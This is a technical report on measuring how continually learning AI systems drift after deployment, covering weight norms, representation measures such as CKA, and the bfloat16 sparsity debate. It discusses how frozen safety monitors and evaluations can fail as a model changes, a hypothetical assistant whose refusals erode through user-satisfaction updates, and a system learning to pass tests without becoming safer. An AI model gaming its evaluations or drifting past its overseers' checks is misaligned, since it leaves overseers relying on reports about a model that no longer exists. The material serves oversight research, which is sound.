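# Measuring drift in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

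## Systems that change after release, and what is measured

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. Usually the developer then fixes the weights, tests the model and releases it, so the model that answers a user in June is the same one that testers examined in January. Some systems, however, keep adjusting themselves in response to what happens in use, and after a few weeks the system in service may differ considerably from the one that passed the tests. Measuring drift means quantifying that difference.

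### Frozen models and adaptive systems

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort systems by where they store what they learn from experience. A frozen model stores nothing, so the same question always produces the same distribution of answers, regardless of who asks. At the level they call CL1 (CL stands for continual learning), information builds up in the context window, the text a language model takes in at one time, and disappears when the session ends. A CL2 system also writes to an external store that outlasts the session, such as a chatbot's memory or the files an agent keeps for itself, but its weights don't change. At CL3, experience changes the weights themselves, and the change persists.

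Let z(s,t) be the internal state of the system after turn t of session s. The system draws its output for an input x from a distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen model, z(s,t) equals z(0,0) for every s and t, so the output distribution depends only on x. If z changes, the distribution for the same x can change too.

An adaptive system is one whose weights or other lasting state keep changing through experience after release. The definition includes CL2 and CL3 but not CL1, which resets. Comparing a CL2 system's weights at two dates cannot measure its drift, because the distance between them is exactly zero however much its answers have changed. A CL2 system is easy to repair, though. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post by Fazl Barez, points out that an operator can delete a harmful document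 from a store, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Both kinds of lasting change can happen in one system that everybody shares or separately for each user. When they happen separately, each user's system has its own history of drift to follow, instead of one history for everybody, and these histories diverge.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from a developer and one-off fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) by a customer, because the system doesn't adapt by itself in either case. Retraining a model every few months produces new versions, and retraining it every few minutes is clearly continual learning, but some of the most interesting deployed systems fall in between, so the boundary is blurry.

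### Systems that already learn from live use

Recommenders are the clearest example of systems that change after release. After showing an item, the system waits for a possible click, then uses the outcome as a training example to update its weights. It periodically copies the new weights to the machines that serve users. *CS3* (2026), which describes one such deployed system, calls the practice widely adopted in industry.

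The recommender in *Monolith* (2022) sends updated values from its training servers to its serving servers every few minutes, but only for the entries that recent data have changed. One reason to send only part of a model is its size. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) estimates that copying a full 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than four hours, and cites industry studies in which even a five-minute delay hurts performance.

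Other cases use reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for each action and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that updates its estimates in real time from the outcomes of its own matches. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), whose paper *Position* argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describe the algorithm as the first documented system of its kind and credit it with over $30 million in additional revenue a year.

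The coding tool Cursor is more similar to language models in general use. Its Tab model proposes the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next step. Speed matters because the training method estimates the next adjustment correctly only if the recorded actions come from the version being trained. Clicks collected before the weights change come from an earlier version. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026) report using the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer coding tasks, with an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass Cursor's own test suites.

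### General-purpose models by late 2026

The large language models behind the well-known chatbots have mostly not changed between releases. In its January 2026 post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable at the time, and was probably still far off. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quoted two people at Anthropic who were more hopeful. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the problem may be less difficult than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

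What followed in the open literature was research. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) began from the premise that effective methods for learning directly from user interactions were still missing, and offered one. It compares a model's reply with what the same model would have written had it already seen the user's next message, and trains on the difference. The tests used recorded conversations. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) set out a full loop, in which the updated model goes back to the user's side to gather experience for the next round. Yet a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik from the same month, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reported, still took it as the basic defect of AI systems that they stop learning once deployed. Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose reference list runs to May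 2026, also place changes to the weights after deployment "under research". (Barez is one of their co-authors, so their paper and the Oxford post are not two independent opinions.)

The newest item is a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which a language model edited some of its own 27 billion weights with the usual training tools switched off. Its best session raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication, and notes that every session started again from the original weights. The edits therefore never accumulated, as they would need to for such a model to drift.

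Some chatbots may learn from live use. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, repeats a claim that xAI's Grok 4.20 updates every week based on real-world usage. This is weak evidence, and the description would fit ordinary weekly retraining by xAI's staff equally well. The evidence that Cursor's Composer learns from live use is stronger. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* traces Composer 2 and 2.5 to Kimi K2.5, an openly available language model from Moonshot, though the gains Cursor has published from live updating are for the earlier Composer 1.5.

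### System drift and data drift

Much of the older writing on drift is about data drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the right answers to them. This report is about system drift, which is a change in the system itself, whether or not its inputs change. Both can lower performance, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot arm's controller in simulation and then freezes it. Behdin and colleagues mention that real robots suffer wear and tear, which changes how they move. The same command now moves the arm slightly less far than it did last year, so the robot drops things. The world has drifted, but every measure of system drift gives zero because the controller is unchanged.

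Cursor's Composer comes close to being an example of a system that changes while its inputs stay the same. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Successive updates therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and the editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. The training rule caused the fall, which could have happened even if programmers' requests had not changed. However, Jackson and colleagues do not report that the mix of requests held steady. A clearer test would replay the same thousand recorded requests to a system that keeps training on them, so that the inputs stay constant while the weights can still change.

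After deployment, changes in the system are often hard to separate from changes in its environment, because the system affects its environment. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like. When Lyft's algorithm assigns a driver, it also moves that driver across the city, so the next decision starts with drivers in different places. Evaluators can isolate changes in the system by comparing its two versions on the same fixed inputs (probe inputs), so that any difference in the results comes from the system.

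### Weights, representations and policy

We can look for the difference in three places, which a toy recommender illustrates. Suppose a news site shows each reader either a sport story or a politics story. It describes a reader by two numbers, x1 and x2, the shares of sport and politics in that reader's recent reading. It then computes two internal values, h1 = w1·x1 and h2 = w2·x2, and a score, z = v1·h1 + v2·h2. It shows the sport story with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

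w1, w2, v1 and v2 are the weights. The internal values h1 and h2 are the activations, and together they form the system's representation of the reader. The policy is the pair of probabilities the system outputs. Jain writes the policy of Cursor Tab as π(a | s, θ), the probability of action a (such as a particular suggestion, or none) in situation s, given weights θ. The toy system has the same structure, with two actions and four weights.

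At time t1 the weights are w1 = 1, w2 = 1, v1 = 1 and v2 = −1. Sport readers then click a lot, and by time t2 the updates have raised w1 to 2 and changed nothing else.

| Reader (x1, x2) | Activations at t1 | Activations at t2 | Probability of sport at t1 | Probability of sport at t2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport only (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.122 |
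| Politics only (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0 |

D(t1, t2) denotes the drift between the system at t1 and the system at t2, with a subscript showing what is measured. Weight drift, the distance between the two sets of weights, is a single number for the whole system. Here D_w(t1, t2) = 1, the length of the change in θ. Representation drift and policy drift depend on the reader, so their notation includes the input x, as in D_π(t1, t2; x). Representation drift is 1 and policy drift is 0.150 for the sport reader, and both are zero for the politics reader. The average policy drift over the three readers, about 0.09, does not match the value for any of them.

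(With only two possible actions, the change in one probability is also the total variation between the two policies, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event.)

Weights are the easiest of the three to compare for anyone who has both versions, because the comparison needs no inputs, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. Pacchiardi and colleagues object to evaluating the internal state because it has a huge number of dimensions, can't be compared across systems, and mostly doesn't correspond to any feature of behaviour. They would rather track a short profile of capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Policy drift is closer to behaviour than weight drift, and it can be measured even when the change is in an external store. However, the measurement covers only the situations that somebody thought to test.

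Measuring a model's representations might reveal problems earlier than measuring its behaviour. The Oxford post suggests that the internal mechanism behind a refusal could decay while the model still passes most behavioural tests, so checking the mechanism would give earlier warning. It also acknowledges that there are no mature tools for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns.

### Why evaluations expire

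People measure drift chiefly because safety evaluations are done on a fixed version of a model. An institute tests a model M and writes a report, which applies to the product as long as the product is still M. If the product learns from use, it becomes M′ and then M″, and the report describes a version that nobody is running any more. Safety monitors have the same weakness if the developer calibrated them on the released version.

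The Oxford post illustrates this with an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses a user's request. The user replies that he is a security professional who needs the answer for his work. Such claims are usually true. An update rule that rewards satisfied users will learn this pattern, and over thousands of such exchanges the threshold for refusing shifts, even with no attacker involved.

CodeBot is hypothetical, and the real evidence is indirect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite cases where one-off training had unexpected side effects. Fine-tuning on narrow misbehaviour has produced misaligned behaviour in broader contexts, and rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made one model more likely to mention goblins. Those models were trained deliberately, so it is an inference that learning gradually from ordinary use would have similar effects. The inference is reasonable because the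 updates also change the weights that produce refusals.

Cursor retests after every update, every five hours, but it does so for one product with one central set of weights, and its tests look mainly for regressions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting after every update infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. The Oxford post also raises the risk that a system will learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting any safer. A drift measure is more limited than a new evaluation. It cannot establish that the present system is safe, but it can show how far that system has moved from the version in the report, and proposals for limits on drift build on this.

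### Drift is often the purpose

An adaptive system is supposed to change. Behdin and colleagues argue that the best systems never stop learning if they still receive a reward signal after deployment and their environment is too large or too changeable to master in advance. They allow exceptions, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game and gains nothing from further play. For a recommender in a shifting market, however, zero drift could mean that updates have silently stopped arriving.

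The size of a change is a poor guide to its merit, as Cursor's two models show. Jain explains the idea behind Tab's training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing nothing is better whenever p is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Taking the 28% as a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so most of the lost suggestions were ones users did not want. Composer also came to act less often when its editing rate fell, but Cursor intervened to stop it. A measure of policy drift would register a move towards inaction in both models, and someone would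 need the acceptance figures or knowledge of the reward's purpose to tell which change was an improvement.

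## Weight drift: the distance between two sets of parameters

Only one weight changed in the toy recommender, so its weight drift was the size of that change. One update to a large model can change nearly all of its billions of weights. A norm turns the list of changes into a single length, but that length depends heavily on which norm is used. No norm of this kind measures how much the model's behaviour has changed.

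### Norms of a weight change

Let Δ = θ(t2) − θ(t1) be the list of changes, with one entry Δ_i for each weight. The L1 norm, Σ|Δ_i|, adds up the absolute values of the changes. The L2 norm, √(ΣΔ_i²), is the ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring gives large individual changes more influence, so L2 responds mainly to weights that moved a long way, while L1 also picks up a slight shift in very many weights.

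The spectral norm takes account of how a layer uses its weights. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, so a change ΔW alters the result by ΔW·x. The spectral norm of ΔW is the greatest length this alteration can have for any input of length 1. It is large if there is some input for which the individual changes reinforce one another. Three changes to a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs show the difference:

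| Change to the layer's 10,000 weights | L1 | L2 | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight moves by +0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight moves by 0.01, with random signs | 100 | 1 | about 0.2 |

The L2 distance is the same in every row. The spectral norm is lower when the signs are random because the small changes then largely cancel for any input.

A change of length 1 is more significant in a model whose weights are small, so it helps to divide by the length of the original weights, ‖Δ‖/‖θ(t1)‖. The same comparison can be made for each weight separately. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.1% of its own size. Under this rule, a weight of 1 that moves by 0.0005 counts as unchanged, while the same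 move is a 100% change for a weight of 0.0005. The drawback is that almost any move is a large relative change for a weight close to zero.

A single figure for the whole model also doesn't show where the change happened. In a model with 32 layers, a total L2 distance of 1 could mean that one layer moved by 1 and the rest didn't move, or that each moved by about 0.18, because the squares of the layers' distances add up to the square of the total. Reporting the distance for each layer separates the two cases. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning had changed a similar share of the weights in almost every layer, except for the layer-normalisation weights (which rescale activations), almost none of which changed. Even a layer may be too coarse a unit, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues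 (2025) mapped the changes inside individual matrices in *The Path Not Taken* and found them concentrated in bands of rows or columns.

L1 and L2 take little computation, since they need one subtraction per weight and a running total. The spectral norm takes more. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full decomposition takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion, operations. If only the largest singular value matters, the usual shortcut is to multiply a trial vector repeatedly by ΔW and its transpose until its direction settles, which takes about 34 million multiplications a round.

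Storing every version of a model may well cost more than computing the distances between them. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). If such a model changed every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports for Composer, keeping every version would take about 25 terabytes a year. Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends only the values that changed in a training step, about 140 megabytes, and the receiver uses them to rebuild the new version exactly. An operator could store a history of versions in the same way.

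### Displacement and path length

All of these norms measure net displacement, the distance between two endpoints. Path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps in between. If a system takes 100 steps of length 0.0001, the path length is 0.01 regardless of direction. The net displacement is also 0.01 if all the steps point the same way, but about 0.001 (√100 × 0.0001) if their directions are random. In a space with so many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number.

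Displacement is the relevant figure for a safety evaluation, because a system that changes and then returns to exactly its old weights is the tested system again, however long the path. Path length can show that a system whose displacement stays small and steady is still changing with every update.

Path length and displacement can differ in real training. In one reinforcement-learning run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, about 20% of the weights ended up different, while another 8% or so received updates that cancelled out, adding to the path length but not to the displacement.

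*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares each new gradient (the direction in which the latest data push the weights) with a running average of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, the cosine between the two was 0.997, so they pointed almost the same way. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, so their directions were essentially unrelated. This suggests that the weights move in a fairly straight line during supervised fine-tuning and wander much more during reinforcement learning. The evidence is only suggestive because AdamW, the training rule studied, averages gradients before it moves the weights, which makes successive steps more similar in direction than the gradients are.

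Displacement needs only two stored versions. Path length needs the whole sequence of versions, and the result depends on how often the operator saves one. If a weight moves up and back down between two saves, the measured path length leaves out that movement. Path lengths are comparable only when the saving interval is the same.

### Different weights, same function

A large displacement does not necessarily change what a model does. For example, take the small network f(x) = v·ReLU(u·x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the weights move from u = 1 and v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1. The changes are 9 and −0.9, so the L2 displacement is √(81 + 0.81), or about 9.04. The function is still the same, because the tenfold decrease in v cancels the tenfold increase in u.

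If u stays at 1 and v moves from 0.05 to −0.05, the displacement is only 0.1, but every non-zero output changes sign. A system that approved on positive outputs and refused on negative ones would now refuse everything it used to approve. Dividing the displacement by the size of the original weights doesn't help, since the harmless move comes to about 640% and the harmful one to about 10%. A Fisher-weighted norm, which weights each parameter's change by how strongly the outputs depend on that parameter, doesn't help much either when the move is as large as the one from 1 to 10, because the dependence changes along the way.

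Large language models can also compute the same function with different weights. Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of a pretrained model in a way that left its answers unchanged, yet a norm would show a large distance between the rotated model and the original. When they trained the rotated model, the updates fell in different places than before.

Hidden units can also change places. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute f(x) = v1·ReLU(u1·x) + v2·ReLU(u2·x), with u1 = 1, v1 = 2, u2 = 3 and v2 = −1. Swapping the units gives u1 = 3, v1 = −1, u2 = 1 and v2 = 2. The function is the same, but the L2 distance between the two sets of parameters is √26, or about 5.1. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

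Reordering is a serious problem when comparing networks trained separately from different random starting points. Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, so most of the distance between the networks may come from the numbering. Reordering matters much less within one continuous training run, because weights change in small steps and two units could swap only if each gradually took on the other's weights. It also matters less, at least at first, for copies of one released model that adapt separately to different users, since they all start with the same order.

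Rescaling can still happen within a run. Many training set-ups include weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. In the small network, it would gradually move u = 10, v = 0.1 towards u = 1, v = 1, as long as training on the data kept the output constant. An operator would measure a displacement approaching 9, even though the system's behaviour had not changed.

### Low-rank adapters

Many systems adapt by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer uses W + (α/r)·B·A, where r is the rank (the number of columns in B and of rows in A) and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

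Weight drift between two versions of an adapter should be measured as the norm of (α/r)(B2·A2 − B1·A1), because the layer uses only the product of the factors, scaled by α/r. Comparing the stored factors directly runs into the rescaling problem again, since multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes both factors but leaves the product the same. More generally, B can absorb any invertible r-by-r matrix if A absorbs its inverse. The L2 norm of a product can be computed from small r-by-r matrices (‖BA‖² is the trace of BᵀB·AAᵀ), without writing out the 16.8 million entries.

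Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measure adapters this way. They trained 27 adapters for a 7-billion-weight model, each to match a frozen copy of the model that had received extra help, such as a demonstration, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased question. They report the L2 norm of the product over all adapted matrices, an effective rank (how many independent directions the change is spread over), and the cosine between pairs of updates.

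The cosine measures whether two systems drifted in similar directions, which length alone cannot show. On the same dataset, the mean cosine was 0.571 between adapters trained with the same kind of help from different sources, and 0.255 between those trained with different kinds of help from the same source. Across datasets, the mean was only 0.034. Davion and Rui ran each condition once, so it is unclear how well two runs of the same condition would agree. Still, an operator with one adapter per user could use the same calculation to check whether the adapters are drifting in a common direction.

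### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Some researchers count the weights that changed instead of measuring a distance. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same, treating differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. They call this share sparsity. After supervised fine-tuning it was only 6% to 15%. In two cases they went back to the starting model and retrained only the weights that had changed. The result matched the fully trained model to within 0.0001 in every weight. Their main explanation was that reinforcement learning trains a model on text close to what it already produces, so little needs to change.

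The size of the weight change seems to follow the same pattern. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average L2 change of about 0.03 after reinforcement learning and 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning, which is nearly 250 times as large.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) doubted that the sparsity was real. In their own experiments, they traced it to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with coarse steps between neighbouring values. When they repeated the training in float32, a finer 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. They also found that weight norms were only weakly related to forgetting.

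Rounding can hide an update. Near a weight of 0.02, the numbers that bfloat16 can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that, 0.00006, rounds back to the old value. A typical training step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by around 0.000001. Even if every step moved the weight in the same direction, the stored value would stay the same for about 60 steps and then jump.

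A fixed tolerance is also unreliable, Zhu and colleagues point out, because the spacing between bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight. The tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used is 10% of a weight of 0.0001. Using a relative test that amounts to checking whether the stored values are exactly equal, Zhu and colleagues still found a clear gap, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But they do not think rounding is the full explanation, because five models trained from the same start with different data and methods had changed overlapping sets of weights. In the layer they tabulated, the overlap was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with around 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding alone would not obviously produce this, although part of the overlap could come from small weights, which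 cross a rounding boundary more easily.

The replies of 2026 mostly support the rounding account and add the learning rate, which scales each training step, as a factor. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same gap between the two formats in a 30-billion-weight model under five kinds of reinforcement learning, and also attributed the sparsity to the conversion to bfloat16. Reinforcement learning usually needs a low learning rate to remain stable, so more of its updates fall below the rounding threshold.

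*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) casts doubt on the original comparison by reporting the learning rates behind the models that Mukherjee and colleagues used. The median was 0.000005 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0000005, ten times lower, for the reinforcement-learning and preference-trained models. The paper also describes experiments in which a small model learned from a larger one, using either its own text or the larger model's. The source of the text made little difference. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of weights moved by less than 0.000001, but at five times that rate only 52% to 60% did. Part of this effect follows almost directly from the measure, because larger steps move more weights past a fixed threshold. The experiments are still better controlled than a comparison of public models, though they test learning from a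 teacher model and not reinforcement learning.

The number of weights that change also depends on the training rule, and it can differ several hundredfold between models that perform about equally well. In a 2026 comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model with AdamW, the usual choice, and with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and gradient descent about 0.01%, yet the two models' average scores in mathematics and science were within a point of each other.

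Useful learning can take place in a small part of a model, and that much of the original claim still holds. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) trained only the 0.1% of weights on which a model's outputs depended most. This produced 85% of the improvement from full training, far more than training a random 0.1% did. The paper also lists limited numerical precision among the causes of sparsity, which narrows the dispute considerably. It is still unclear whether training on a model's own text has a separate effect.

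The sparsity may not last in an adaptive system. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that it falls as training goes on. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw it fall in one run, then level off at around 80%, but an adaptive system may train for far longer than that run did.

Rounding also means that there may be two models to measure. Training software commonly keeps a float32 master copy of the weights and serves a rounded bfloat16 copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that the served copy lagged the master by 50 to 150 steps. On 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised the accuracy of an unrounded model from 17% to 84%, while the rounded one was still at 19% after three steps. Their standard model has 1.7 billion weights, so a step of about 0.000001 in each has an L2 length of only 0.04 or so. (A jump that large after one step probably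 reflects a change in how the model formats or finishes its answers more than any new skill in logic.)

Users interact with the served copy, so that is the copy to compare with the version testers examined. The master still needs monitoring because it holds changes that have not yet reached users. If the operator switches to a finer number format, those changes reach users all at once, without further training. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the master sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the served copy.

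## Representation drift: changes in internal activations

Rescaling or reordering a network changes its weights but not its function, so weight drift can be large even when users see no difference. Activations are more closely tied to behaviour than weights are. To compare them, an evaluator runs the same probe inputs through the reference snapshot and the current version, records one layer's activations each time, and measures how much the two records differ.

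With n probe inputs and a layer of p units, each record is a table with n rows and p columns. X is the old table and Y is the new one, with rows x_i and y_i for input i. A language model produces a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the evaluator has to choose what to record for each input, such as the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The evaluator must also give both versions the same stored text. If each version generated its own continuation, differences in the text would contribute to differences between the tables. A table for 1,000 probe inputs and a layer of 4,096 units takes about 8 megabytes in 16-bit format, far less than a copy of the weights.

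### Four measures

| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L2 distance | (1/n) Σ‖y_i − x_i‖ | None |
| Mean cosine distance | (1/n) Σ(1 − x_i·y_i / (‖x_i‖‖y_i‖)) | Any change in an activation's length |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | the smallest ‖Y − XQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q | Rotation, reflection and renumbering of units |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | The same, and uniform scaling |

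For a table, ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The evaluator subtracts each column's mean before computing the last two measures, so shifting all the activations by the same amount doesn't affect them either. CKA is a similarity score from 0 to 1, and a drop indicates drift. Roughly, it compares which inputs resemble which others in each version, regardless of where their activations lie.

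Cosine distance ignores changes in an activation's length, as the toy recommender from the first section shows. The sport reader's activation went from (1, 0) to (2, 0), an L2 distance of 1 but a cosine distance of 0, because its direction stayed the same. Yet the recommender's policy changed more for this reader than for any other, since its output depends on the activation's length. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length in the next step, so cosine distance may be the better choice for them.

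Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) and showed why a measure should not ignore every invertible linear transformation, as some older measures do. These transformations include stretching one direction and squashing another. If the layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, a measure that ignores them all gives the same result for any two representations, related or not.

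### A rotation, with the old readout and a new one

Suppose a layer has two units, and a readout adds their activations, a and b, and approves a request if the sum is positive. Further training rotates the representation by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

| Probe input | Activation before | Activation after | Score before | Frozen readout after | Retrained readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
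| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The mean L2 distance is 2.12, which is more than the average length of the activations themselves (1.5). Every cosine distance is 1 because the old and new activations are at right angles. The Procrustes distance is 0 because it removes the effect of rotation. CKA is 68/(√68 × √68) = 1, since XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 8, and YᵀX has −2 and 8 off its diagonal.

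A readout retrained after the rotation learns to subtract the first number from the second, which restores every original score. The frozen readout now wrongly refuses C and approves D, so it is right about two of the four requests, no better than chance.

The later layers of an adaptive system usually train along with the earlier ones, so they can adjust as a rotation develops. A frozen readout can't adjust. Examples include a safety classifier that the developer trained on the released model's activations and never updated, and a search index of embeddings (activations that serve as descriptions of items) from an older version. Arbitrary rotations also affect how well a trained model's own layers work together. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that the similarity score stays at 1 under these rotations while the error on the task typically varies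 greatly.

The right measure therefore depends on whether the readout that uses the representation will be retrained. If it will, Procrustes distance or CKA is appropriate. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many measures of this kind amount to comparing the best linear readouts that could be fitted to each representation. If the readout is frozen, L2 distance is safer, though it can raise false alarms. In the example, A moved twice as far as C (2.83 against 1.41) but kept its score because it moved at right angles to the direction the readout uses. An operator who has the frozen readout can avoid this problem by running it on both tables and comparing the scores.

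Model stitching is a similar test for the model's internal layers. It feeds one network's activations into the upper layers of another, usually through a small trained adapter. When the updated model's activations are fed into the old model, stitching with an adapter tests whether they still contain the information in a usable form, and stitching without one tests whether the old upper layers can still use them unchanged. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured by stitching, and that CKA values have no intuitive meaning on their own.

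### Where CKA goes wrong

CKA can fall close to zero when a single activation moves far enough. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a representation, moved some of the copy's points away from the rest, and derived the value that CKA approaches as the distance grows. If only one of n points moves, and its activation started with a typical length, the limit is roughly √d/n, where d is the effective number of dimensions the data occupy. With 10,000 probe inputs and d = 100, the limit is roughly 0.001, even though 9,999 of the activations are unchanged.

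The larger the group of points that moves, the less far it has to move to lower CKA. In a trained image classifier, Davari and colleagues shifted one group of images in a direction that did not cross any boundary between classes. CKA fell to about 0, while a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeated this kind of test with a different measure, which dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78 while CKA kept falling.

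Davari and colleagues also trained a network to preserve its outputs while pushing the CKA values between its layers towards chosen patterns, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They did not mean to discredit CKA, and they accept that the problematic transformations may never occur in many applications. But an operator who rewards a system for keeping its CKA high should not then treat a high CKA as evidence that its representations have changed little.

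The opposite error is a high CKA despite a change that matters. I think this is more worrying for anyone monitoring a deployed system than it is as a mathematical problem.

Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions barely changed CKA, although classifiers trained on the representation became significantly less accurate. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another, which carries the decision to refuse, has a variance of 1. If training removes the second direction completely, CKA is 100/√10,001, or 0.99995. The Procrustes distance, with both tables scaled to length 1, is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.41, which is small but visible. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that the measures differ because CKA squares the contribution of each main direction before adding them up, so the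 large ones dominate, whereas the Procrustes calculation adds them unsquared.

Using too few probe inputs also inflates CKA. Random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another and equally far apart, so any two random sets of points have almost the same internal geometry. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with 4,096 units, CKA is about 0.97 with 115 inputs and still about 0.29 with 10,000. The bias is usually smaller for real activations because they occupy fewer effective dimensions, and some of the measured similarity between two versions of one model is real. But the bias still compresses the scale, so real drift lowers the score only slightly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version, which can range from −1 to 1. In *Objective drives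 the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images.

### Benchmarks

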